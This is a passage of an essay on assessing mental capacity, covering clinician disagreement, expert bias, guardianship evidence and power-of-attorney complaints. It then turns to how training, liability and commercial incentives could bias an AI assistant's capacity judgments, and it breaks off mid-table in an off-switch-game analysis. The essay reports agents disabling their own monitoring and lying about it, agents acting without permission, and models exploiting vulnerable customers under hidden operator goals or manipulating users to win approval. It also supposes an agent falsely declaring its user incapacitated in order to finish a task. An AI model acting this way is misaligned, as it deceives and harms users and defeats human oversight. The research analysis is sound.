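A quarter is consistent with a 2011 systematic review by Laura Sessums and colleagues, which Sugano and colleagues cite. The review estimated that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity.

Sugano and colleagues suggest that the doctors noticed so little because none of these patients had refused treatment. Relatives who took part in the conversations may also have covered for the patients. Fassassi and colleagues observe that busy clinicians tend to presume capacity unless a patient refuses treatment or shows obvious signs of a problem.

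This habit protects most people from needless testing, but it means that people get tested when someone disagrees with their choices. If the user had asked to keep her $40,000 in savings, nobody would have called a doctor, however poorly she understood her finances. An independent certifier can't correct for this, because the certifier sees only the people someone else refers.

A diagnosis can also sway the assessor. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment. A doctor who reads a dementia diagnosis in the user's file before assessing her may expect too little of her.

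### Two doctors, two answers

Since the psychiatrist in Lausanne worked alone, her results can't show whether a second psychiatrist would have agreed. Marson and colleagues (1997) tested agreement between physicians in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*. They recorded 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people in a standard interview about consent to treatment. Five physicians with experience of judging competence in dementia watched the recordings without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

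The five physicians agreed 98% of the time about whether the healthy participants had capacity, but only 56% of the time about those with Alzheimer's disease. For the participants with Alzheimer's disease, kappa, a measure of agreement, was about 0.14, where 0 means assessors agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. The physicians had all seen the same answers to the same questions, so they must have differed over what counted as good enough.

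One remedy is to tell assessors which standard to apply. *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson et al., 2000) found that agreement improved when physicians judged people with Alzheimer's disease against specific legal standards, although it was still far from complete. In another study, of 40 patients whose assessment included two structured capacity tools, the average kappa between raters was 0.76. The patients raters disagreed about had cognitive test scores between those of the clearly capable and the clearly incapable. A high average may therefore hide considerable disagreement about borderline patients, whose capacity is most likely to be disputed.

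Structured tools help assessors score the same answers in the same way. Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues (2025), in *Project DECIDE II*, report more than 80% agreement on each item of a German tool for people with dementia. But someone still has to decide how low a score must be before the person loses the right to make the decision. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, a cut-off based on healthy people's scores classed 31 participants, or 84% of the Alzheimer's group, as incapable on at least one ability. A cut-off based on expert judgment classed 23 of the group, or 62%, that way, so eight people's status depended on the choice of cut-off.

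Training does not guarantee that assessors will agree, either. In the related field of disability benefits, *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* describes two studies meant to compare limited with intensive training of psychiatrists. The psychiatrists used a structured interview to estimate how much work a claimant could do. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 in one study and 0.44 in the other, and the researchers rated both as only fair.

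Few clinicians use the structured tools. Karneboge and colleagues report that 4% of psychiatrists do. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, published in October 2026, notes that there is no standard procedure for the assessment and that treating physicians can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

Some disputes also depend on facts that no interview can settle. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* (Poppe, Elger and colleagues, 2020) analysed interviews with Swiss physicians about their hardest cases. One patient with moderate dementia had named her son as her main guardian in an advance directive and later accused him of stealing her money. Her physician couldn't certify that the accusation was irrational or tell whether she had had capacity when she signed the directive, so the case went to the adult protection authorities.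 The accusation may have been a symptom if the son was honest. But if he was stealing, it was evidence that she understood her situation fairly well, and a doctor who took his word would have helped him silence her.

### Experts and the side that hires them

The sister's doctor may be unrelated to everyone involved and still want to help the person who called. Psychologists have studied this most closely among forensic experts, who assess people for courts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files on the same offenders. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence.

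Forensic experts attended a two-day workshop on evaluating sexually violent offenders, then scored four real cases using two standard tools for predicting future crimes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than did those who thought they were working for the defence.

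The largest difference between the prosecution and defence groups' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, an expert in the middle of the prosecution group would have given an offender a higher score than about 80% of the defence group did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the gap was wider on the more subjective of the two instruments. That is worrying for capacity assessment, because a doctor often has no numerical scale for deciding whether someone can "use or weigh" information.

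In real cases lawyers choose their experts, so if prosecution experts give higher scores, the reason may only be that prosecutors hire experts who already tend to score high. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) explains that field studies can't separate this selection effect from the effect of being hired. In the experiment, the researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were working for, so selection can't explain the difference in scores. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) describes two ways the difference could arise. Experts may come to feel part of a team, and they may give more weight to evidence that fits the team's position without noticing.

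*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* summarises surveys in which forensic evaluators rated themselves as less biased than their colleagues. The evaluators named willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, but neither can do much about a bias that an evaluator doesn't notice.

The experiment involved sex offenders and two opposing sides, whereas a doctor who certifies incapacity for a power of attorney may have no opponent, so the 0.85 figure doesn't apply here. The same mechanism plausibly does, because the sister would still choose the doctor, describe the problem and pay the bill. Washington bars doctors who are related to the principal or the agent from certifying incapacity, but this rule doesn't address loyalty to a client.

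An agent who dislikes one doctor's answer may try another, which can make a false finding of incapacity more likely. Suppose each doctor wrongly finds 3.5% of capable people incapable, as the chief residents in Lausanne did, and their errors are independent. A capable woman whose sister takes her to one doctor has a 3.5% chance of a false finding. If the sister may consult up to three doctors and stop at the first who agrees with her, the chance rises to about 10%. It would be higher still if the doctors were biased.

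A principal can avoid much of this by naming her own doctor in the document while she is well. If she hasn't, a court or other neutral body could pick the assessor and set the fee, and the agent could be required to disclose any earlier opinion on her capacity. These measures give the assessor less reason to take the agent's side, but they don't make the assessor more skilful.

### What guardianship judges have to go on

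A judge who hears a guardianship petition can correct a poor assessment only if the file contains enough to reveal the problem. In *Clinical Evidence in Guardianship of Older Adults Is Inadequate*, Moye, Wood and colleagues (2007) graded the written clinical evidence in 298 case files from Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Colorado. Colorado, which had reformed its statute most, earned a B, while Massachusetts, which had reformed little, earned a D–. The researchers found nearly two thirds of the written evidence from Massachusetts illegible.

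The legible reports often stated a conclusion without supporting it. Many didn't say which tasks the person could no longer manage, and almost none recorded what the person valued or preferred. The people concerned rarely attended their own hearings. A judge reading such a file about the user might learn that she had dementia and "cannot manage her affairs", but not whether she understood the transfer or had always given money away freely.

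Orders were narrower where the evidence was better. Colorado judges limited the guardian's powers in 34% of cases, while the files from the other two states contained only one limited order. Moye and colleagues call their study preliminary, and a comparison of three states can't show that the statutes caused the difference. Colorado may have had more money for its courts or more interested clinicians. Still, it is reasonable to think that a judge can't leave a woman in charge of buying her groceries if the doctor's report doesn't say whether she can do it.

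*Custodian for elderly with memory impairment in Sweden* (Björkstén, Fälldin and Ulfvarson, 2014) reports similar weaknesses. It examined 260 physicians' statements to the court and found that their quality varied. It also says that many doctors don't know how to assess mental capacity, while most lawyers and judges know little about medicine. Doctors may therefore be relying on lawyers and judges to catch their mistakes, and vice versa.

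In *Guardianship determinations* (2007), probate judges, elder-law attorneys and professional guardians read descriptions of imaginary older adults and rated possible responses. They were reluctant to endorse full guardianship even when the evidence warranted it, and they preferred informal help from the family. Yet the best available American data indicate that most real guardianship orders remove a person's rights wholesale. Part of the gap may be because the imaginary cases had clear facts and didn't involve exhausted relatives in the courtroom.

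Nobody can say with confidence how often American judges refuse a guardianship petition altogether. At a 2004 hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, a senator reported that most courts surveyed by federal auditors did not even track how many guardianships were active. Studies that sample only successful applications can't show how often judges refuse. *Medical certification of incapacity in guardianship applications*, for example, covers 360 medical reports behind 183 Scottish applications, all drawn from 1,821 orders that courts had already granted. It also reports that 45% of applicants wanted a guardianship of indefinite duration.

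Even a reliable refusal rate would be hard to interpret. If judges granted nearly every petition, they might be approving whatever reached them, or lawyers might be dissuading families from filing weak petitions. To find out which, researchers would have to reassess the capacity of a sample of the people concerned, including some whose relatives never went to court.

Judges also need fresh evidence after they appoint a guardian, since people can regain capacity and an independent finding made at the start can't show that. In Iowa, guardians must periodically file documents about the person's medical condition. Swenson (2020), in *Patterns of Court Monitoring of Guardianship Practice in Iowa*, sampled open cases across the state's 99 counties. In more than half of the cases the guardian had missed at least one filing deadline, and in a third the guardian had missed one within the previous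 two years.

### The wait for an assessor

Independent assessments are delayed when there are too few assessors to meet demand. Under England's rules on detention, councils completed only 20% of standard applications within the statutory 21 days in 2021–22, down from 24% the year before, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in England continue to rise*.

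Demand has grown since then. Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards increase 11% in single year* reports that councils received an estimated 332,455 applications in 2023–24 and completed 323,870, about 8,600 fewer. By August 2025, inspectors had found that 67% of the councils they had visited needed to improve their arrangements. The most common fault was failing to process requests lawfully or on time, according to an analysis by the Social Care Institute for Excellence in Local Government Lawyer's *Almost 70% of local authorities require improvements to Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards*. The institute warned that the failure to reform the system was contributing to unlawful detentions and preventable deaths.

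The delay harms the person the assessment is meant to protect. A woman who could have told an assessor in the first week that she understood her options and wanted to go home may be locked in for months before she gets the chance. Independent assessment works only if someone also decides what happens in the meantime. For example, if a recipient wants a payment today and a doctor can't see the user for three weeks, someone has to decide whether the payment should wait.

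### Complaints about agents in England

England lets agents judge incapacity themselves and investigates afterwards, so its official figures are the closest we have to a record of how that approach performs. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 10,620,245 powers of attorney on the register at the end of March 2026. People raised 13,183 concerns during the year, 17% more than the year before. The office directed 9,538 of these to other services and accepted 3,645 for investigation.

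The office closed 2,982 investigations in the same period. Thirteen per cent led to action in the Court of Protection, and another 5% led to some other measure, such as asking the agent to submit revised accounts. The office took no further action in the remaining 82%, either because its inquiries had resolved the problem or because it found no evidence of one. In one of these cases, a care home had served an eviction notice over unpaid fees. The agents had stolen nothing, but they were so overwhelmed by the choice between selling the house and deferring payment that they had made no decision.

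In another case, a local council reported agents who were neglecting a principal's care and giving away the principal's money. The agents refused to produce accounts, so investigators obtained bank records, which showed that the principal was in debt. The court revoked both powers. The case shows that later control can work when an outsider notices the harm and someone other than the agent holds the records, although by then the principal had suffered serious injuries.

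Investigations are also slow. They took an average of 198 working days, or more than nine months, against a target of 70 and an average of 138 the year before. The office completed 97% of its initial risk assessments within two days, so it can identify urgent cases quickly even if it can't finish investigating them quickly. An agent emptying an account could do most of the damage long before an average investigation ended.

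There were about 1.2 concerns for every 1,000 registered powers, but this figure is not the rate of abuse. The concerns include complaints about deputies, whom courts appoint, while the register includes many powers that nobody has begun to use. More importantly, the count leaves out abuse that nobody noticed or reported. Better publicity can also increase complaints, and the office partly attributes the rise to public awareness.

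The figures are even less useful for measuring false findings of incapacity. The office doesn't publish a separate count of agents who took over while the principal could still decide, and its role is to investigate how agents treat people who lack capacity. In the case of the neglected principal, it gained the power to investigate after an assessment found that the principal couldn't deal with the concerns or the power of attorney alone. A woman whose sister wrongly treats her as incapable might be told to revoke the power of attorney herself, but that would help little if the bank now takes instructions only from her sister.

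### Comparing certified and self-certifying agents

To learn whether independent certification prevents abuse, researchers would need to compare agents who need a certificate with similar agents who don't. No study has randomly assigned people to the two arrangements. Comparing England with Washington wouldn't isolate the effect of certification, because England also has a public register, an investigating office and a specialist court. Comparing American families who chose springing powers with those who chose immediate ones could also mislead, because people who already distrust a relative may be more likely to ask for a certificate, which would make certificates appear to cause abuse.

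A randomized trial would be possible in principle. Lawyers could invite clients with no strong preference to be randomly assigned a kind of power of attorney, and independent clinicians could later examine the principals whose agents had taken over. But most clients would keep their capacity for years, and proven abuse might be so rare that the trial would need many thousands of them. Researchers would also have to look for principals who lost money while a bank waited for a doctor's letter. Requiring a certificate could prevent some thefts by agents but still do harm if it delayed help for people whom strangers were robbing.

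## What could bias an AI system's judgment of its own user?

An AI assistant can have a conflict of interest without having motives of its own. Developers train these systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the businesses that deploy them add their own instructions. If the training or the instructions favour one answer about whether a user can decide for herself, the system's judgments will lean that way.

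Bias can shift the point at which an AI system judges a user incapable, even if the system is good at telling confused people from clear-headed ones. Suppose an assistant rates each user's confusion about a decision from 0 to 100 and treats anyone above 70 as incapable. If the developer fears lawsuits, the cut-off might drift down to 50, and more users who were capable of deciding would lose control of their decisions. If the developer fears annoying its customers, the cut-off might drift up to 90, and the assistant would carry out more instructions from people who didn't understand them. In both cases, the assistant would still rank its users in the same order. Training can have much the same effect on a language model, even though nobody sets such a number by hand.

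### Finishing the task

Developers want agents that can work for hours or days without giving up, but that persistence can become a problem when the user changes her mind. Suppose the 74-year-old user asked her assistant to sell her house, and it has spent six weeks on surveys, listings and offers. The day before she is due to sign, she tells it to stop. If training rewarded the assistant for finishing tasks, her instruction blocks the rewarded outcome, and judging her confused would give the assistant a reason to continue with the sale.

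The same training would bias the assistant towards finding that she was capable when she gave her instruction in March, since a valid sale needs a capable seller. An assistant with this bias might also treat her as capable when she asks it to send the $40,000, but as muddled when she tries to cancel an hour later.

In a related case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model in 2026 and took steps to reduce the model's tendency to act without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, attributes this behaviour to training for persistence, which the model carried past the limits it was supposed to respect. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which could directly distort a judgment of capacity. If the user says, "I told you to check with me first," and the assistant has lost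 that instruction, it may conclude that her memory is at fault.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents doing ordinary coding work weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

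Neither case involved doubts about anyone's capacity, and two incidents can't show how often agents behave this way. But they do show that a system can notice a limit on its authority and still treat an instruction about something else as permission to exceed it. An instruction to "take over if I can't manage" would give an agent a much stronger basis for claiming permission, because it does grant authority, on a condition that the agent interprets.

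No study appears to have observed a model declaring its user incapacitated to gain more freedom to act. The risk is an inference from these incentives and from systems that have overstepped in other ways. Researchers could test for it by showing a model identical conversations with a user and varying only whether a finding of incapacity would let the model finish its task. If the model found incapacity more often when the finding would let it finish, that would be direct evidence of the bias.

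### Lawsuits and sales

Liability gives developers a reason to have their agents judge users impaired. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged a minor to self-harm, and others alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and contributed to suicides and a murder-suicide. New York legislators have advanced a bill that would bar chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue over violations. There is not yet a settled doctrine of liability for AI agents, but developers can still worry about being sued.

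The two possible mistakes about the $40,000 would cost the developer very different amounts. A user who lost her savings while obviously confused would have a sympathetic case and a full transcript to support it. A capable user whose assistant refused to send the money would probably switch to a competitor rather than sue. A developer that mainly feared lawsuits would therefore prefer an assistant that judged too many people impaired.

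Liability could also have the opposite effect. If courts held that a developer had to act whenever its system recognised a user's confusion, the developer might save money by building a system that never did. No published study appears to show that developers' fear of lawsuits has shifted a model's judgments of capacity in either direction.

The developer's commercial interests more often favour treating the user as capable, because a capable user can keep chatting, subscribing and buying. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ads may appear below ChatGPT's responses for eligible users on its Free and Go tiers, and that Google can show them above, below and sometimes within its AI Overviews. Platforms have so far mostly used clearly labelled ads. A labelled ad need not affect the assistant's judgment of the user, but it gives the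 company a reason to keep her using the product.

The danger is greater when the model itself receives the commercial instruction. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 models by Wu and colleagues. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. The models even promoted payday loans when their system prompts, the standing instructions that users don't see, included directions to do so.

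Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a thirty-token request removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products, which are the ones a vulnerable user most needs protection from. Users also have to suspect a bias and know what to ask for, and someone struggling to weigh the terms of a loan probably won't.

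### When a business writes the instructions

Many people use assistants that another business, the operator, has deployed on its website. If the operator is a bank, its interests could bias the assistant's judgment of a customer's capacity in either direction. The bank profits from treating a loan applicant as capable of borrowing. But if it had to refund customers who lost money to scams, it would save money by treating a customer as incapable when she wanted to pay a stranger. Both interests could affect how the assistant judges the same customer on the same day, if she applied for a loan and then tried to send the money to an online friend.

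In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants exploit customers' vulnerabilities when an operator gives the assistants a hidden goal. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, across 12 areas including finance and insurance. They recorded which option each of 15 models recommended, then instructed the model to steer customers towards the other. In some messages the customer disclosed a difficulty, such as being very short of money, and in matching messages the customer said the opposite.

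In one example, an airline customer with little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Among the nine open-source models, an openly worded instruction raised the share of replies pushing the goal from 13.9% to 54.1%. It also raised the exploitation rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for those who weren't distressed.

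The models exploited customers who said they didn't understand such things slightly less than customers who said they did, and saying they had nobody to talk to made no difference. Those two disclosures are the closest to the user's situation, so the experiment doesn't show that models single out people who may lack capacity. But the user's savings and loneliness might come up in the same conversation, and an assistant with a sales goal could well present her wish for company as a reason to buy.

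Developers can apparently reduce this behaviour. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies at every instruction level. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies under the open instruction, but exploited customers' financial strain less than their comfort.

Outsiders would find it hard to prove what the operator had done. Jiang and colleagues trained software to distinguish exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk, and it was right about 79% of the time when given only the reply. But when the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, software trained on openly worded instructions did little better than chance at telling whether an operator had told the assistant to pressure the customer. The experiment used invented customers who each sent a single message, and it measured what the assistants wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice.

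### Learning from users' approval

Developers can also train a model on its users' reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method that learned to predict positive reactions in live traffic. The method increased use but also created pressure to game the reward. The paper adds that optimising for immediate satisfaction can reduce long-term trust and promote dependence.

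A habit of pleasing users works much like a bias towards finding them capable. An assistant that tells a user her online friend sounds genuine leaves the decision with her and removes a reason to check on her, even though it hasn't formally found that she has capacity.

An early experiment suggested that this training would harm the most susceptible users most. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a few random conversations would therefore probably have missed the manipulation.

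In a more recent paper, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't tell who wants flattery. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from zero to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

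For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the model told 3 to 4 percentage points more of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. It still separated posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more readily. This is the drifting cut-off described earlier, in a different judgment. A test that checked only whether an assistant could rank users by how confused they were would miss the same kind of drift in its findings of capacity. Standard benchmarks for flattery mostly missed the change in the Reddit experiment.

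Asking for honesty didn't help much. In models trained with validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 13 percentage points when the posters made no request and by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. If the user says, "Be honest, is he a scammer?", training on other people's reactions may still soften the answer she gets.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the model information about what each user wanted during training, it instead targeted the users who wanted validation. It endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. A personal assistant that has read years of its user's messages may be closer to this situation, since the messages contain ample evidence of what pleases her. However, both experiments used simulated users, and real people seldom state their wish for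 validation so plainly.

### When the assistant helps create the evidence

An assistant that has worked for a woman for three years may have caused some of the symptoms it is judging, whereas a doctor examining a stranger usually hasn't. If the assistant has paid all of her bills, she may not know what she spends on electricity, and an assessor could mistake her ignorance for early dementia. If it has drafted her messages to a man she met online, their fluency doesn't show that she understands the relationship, and it could make her look more capable than she is.

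The assistant can also reinforce a false belief and later cite it as a symptom. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, discusses reports of conversations in which frightened or uncertain users described what was happening to them and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who read the exchanges said that ordinary supportive language had become part of the user's evidence for that interpretation. If the assistant then told a doctor that the user held a fixed false belief, it would be correct but would omit its own contribution to that belief.

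*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence of how often assistants might have such effects. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Its two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest on a scale from none to severe.

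The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to hand over actions that should reflect her own values. They called this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

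| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The $40,000 question is about both money and a relationship, so we can infer little about its risk from the rate for software.

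In some conversations with signs of dependence, users asked for direction before nearly everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. An assistant that encouraged such a user to rely on it would also leave fewer people who could contradict its account of her.

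In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true even when users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reward an assistant for confusing users, as long as they don't notice.

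It is less clear whether training turns those ratings into behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This kind of training may do little to create the problem, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

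The definition of severe vulnerability included "severely compromised capacity", so in a loose sense Claude was already judging its users' capacity on a large scale. But the label covered people in acute crisis generally and didn't follow the legal test, and the researchers used it only to study conversations. They do not report any assistant taking control from a user. They also couldn't follow individuals from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't see whether dependence developed over years.

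The assistant's records are therefore weaker evidence than they look. An assessor learns more from what the user tells another person who has shown her the bills and explained how romance scams work than from the assistant's log of her mistakes.

### Can an AI agent be loyal?

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't meet the traditional duty of undivided loyalty to the principal. The companies that train, host and adapt the model all shape its behaviour, so their interests influence it before the user types anything. Outsiders can influence it too, because it reads instructions and ordinary text the same way and can't reliably verify who is speaking. In one case the paper cites, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent.

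A scammer could trick an assistant into wrongly judging its user incapacitated. The scammer might send an email posing as the user's niece, warning that her aunt is getting confused and shouldn't be allowed to change her passwords. If the assistant believed the email, it would stop the user from locking the scammer out of her accounts.

Cheong and colleagues add that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. They also think undivided loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because an agent that ignored its developer's safety limits whenever its user asked could help that user harm other people.

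The best reply is to place the duty on the developer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers should use their control over an assistant in its users' interests, and should not let engagement, retention or revenue drive design choices that mainly sacrifice users' welfare. A company, unlike its software, can lose money and customers, but because so many companies are involved, it may be hard to prove which one caused the harm. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) answers the henchman objection by proposing that developers train agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law. It also warns that a company's secret instructions to an agent can violate the duty of loyalty.

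The uniform act allows people with conflicts of interest to serve as agents, such as a sister who expects to inherit, so a conflict doesn't by itself disqualify an AI agent from paying bills or booking doctor's appointments. A conflict is a much stronger reason not to let the agent make a disputed finding of incapacity that expands its own power.

Disclosure can help with the remaining conflicts, but only if it comes before the user loses capacity. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, and proposes that a fiduciary assistant disclose its conflicts, eliminate them or refuse to serve. A user who has lost capacity may be unable to weigh a disclosure, and a refusal could leave her with nobody to pay the electricity bill. If she learns of the conflict while she is well, she can still choose another assistant or name someone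 else to judge her capacity.

The user also can't count on the assistant to report whether a conflict of interest affected a particular finding. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models' written reasoning omitted factors that had influenced their answers, much as forensic experts fail to notice their own bias. Even a developer with no ads or products to sell must decide how confused a user has to be before its assistant stops obeying her, knowing that mistakes in one direction are more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

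## When does decision theory tell a machine to stop deferring to a person?

An assistant whose only objective is its user's welfare, judged by her own preferences, would have a reason to overrule her in some cases, even with no ads to show, no sales targets and no legal department behind it. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, gives conditions for when such an assistant should defer to her and when it should stop.

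### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by her own preferences. She knows the utility of an action, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The table gives her utility in each case, where U is the utility of the action and may be negative.

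| Robot's choice | She would switch it off | She would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game fits any decision a machine could leave to a person, not only whether to switch it off. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to freeze the user's account before her $40,000 goes out. A freeze is worth +10 to her if the recipient is a swindler and −20 if he is the contractor she hired to fix her roof, because the work would stop and her other payments would bounce. Leaving the account alone is worth 0. If the probability of fraud is 0.7, freezing without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly better than doing nothing. If she always knows the right answer, asking her first is worth 0.7 × 10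 = 7, because she allows the freeze when it helps and blocks it when it doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the robot's incentive to wait Δ:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth U to her. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. In the example, Δ is 7 − 1 = 6.

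Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows the action if U is zero or more and blocks it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. She blocks only actions that would have hurt her, so a robot whose objective is her utility loses nothing by letting her choose.

Waiting for a person's decision is better than acting alone even when the robot is confident, but the gain may be small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. If her utility could be anything from −40 to 60 with equal probability, booking outright has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking has 40 and asking has 40.5. In the second case,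 an assistant that misheard her answer 2% of the time would do better to book without asking.

The theorem makes further assumptions about the robot. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the robot must already be trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. Neth adds that the robot must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gave extra weight to worst cases could reasonably turn down free information, because the information might mislead it.

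### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

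Theorem 2 extends the game to people who make mistakes. It assumes that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve, and it gives the incentive to wait as:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

- μ is the robot's average estimate of what the action is worth, and |μ| is its size, ignoring the sign.
- σ² is the variance of that estimate, so it grows with the robot's uncertainty.
- π′(U) is the slope of π(U), or how much more likely she is to allow the action as it gets better for her.
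- C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and Pr(C) is the robot's probability for it.

The first product is what her judgment contributes, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait only if the first is larger. In the toddler's case, σ² is small and the slope is nearly flat, so the car should keep driving. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong about it.

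When they plot these results, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. Incapacity often doesn't fit this pattern, since a user with a delusion about one man might pay every bill correctly and make a mistake only on the largest payment of her life. Wängberg and colleagues drop both the bell curve and the assumption about errors. Their version uses only the chance that the action is good, the action's average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the chance that the human answers correctly in each case.

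### Two estimates, both from the machine

In the account example, suppose the user gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether or not a freeze would help her. Asking her is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. Freezing without asking is still worth 1, so asking is better as long as e is below about 0.46. The assistant should let her decide even if she gets four answers in ten wrong.

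Suppose the assistant wrongly puts the probability of fraud at 0.95. It then values freezing at 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and asking at 9.5 − 10.5e.

| | Correct probability (0.7) | Overconfident assistant (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
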